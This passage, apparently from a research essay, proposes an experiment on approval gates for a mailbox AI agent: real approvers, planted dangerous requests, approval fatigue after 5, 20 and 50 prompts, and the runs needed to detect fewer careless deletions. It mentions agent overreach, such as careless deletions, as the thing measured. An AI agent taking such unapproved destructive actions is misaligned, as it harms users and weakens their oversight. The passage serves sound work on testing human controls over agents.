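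A test for the mailbox agent should use real approvers, because a simulated approver would never get tired and would make every extra prompt look useful. Researchers could plant a few dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and measure how often people catch them after 5, 20 and 50 prompts. They should also measure whether the agent finishes the job and how much time the user spends on approvals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares permission systems on both of these measures, and on the number of prompts and how much overreach they block.

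Every approval gate should have the same pinned rules and backups. Otherwise, a rule that tightens approval as context grows could get credit for preventing accidents that a short reminder would have prevented without interrupting anyone.

Such a test would need about 10,800 runs per gate to detect a fall in careless deletions from 2% to 1.5% of runs, according to the formula in the section on measurement. Researchers could first use recorded runs to find triggers that catch many dangerous actions with few extra prompts, then test only the most promising ones with people.
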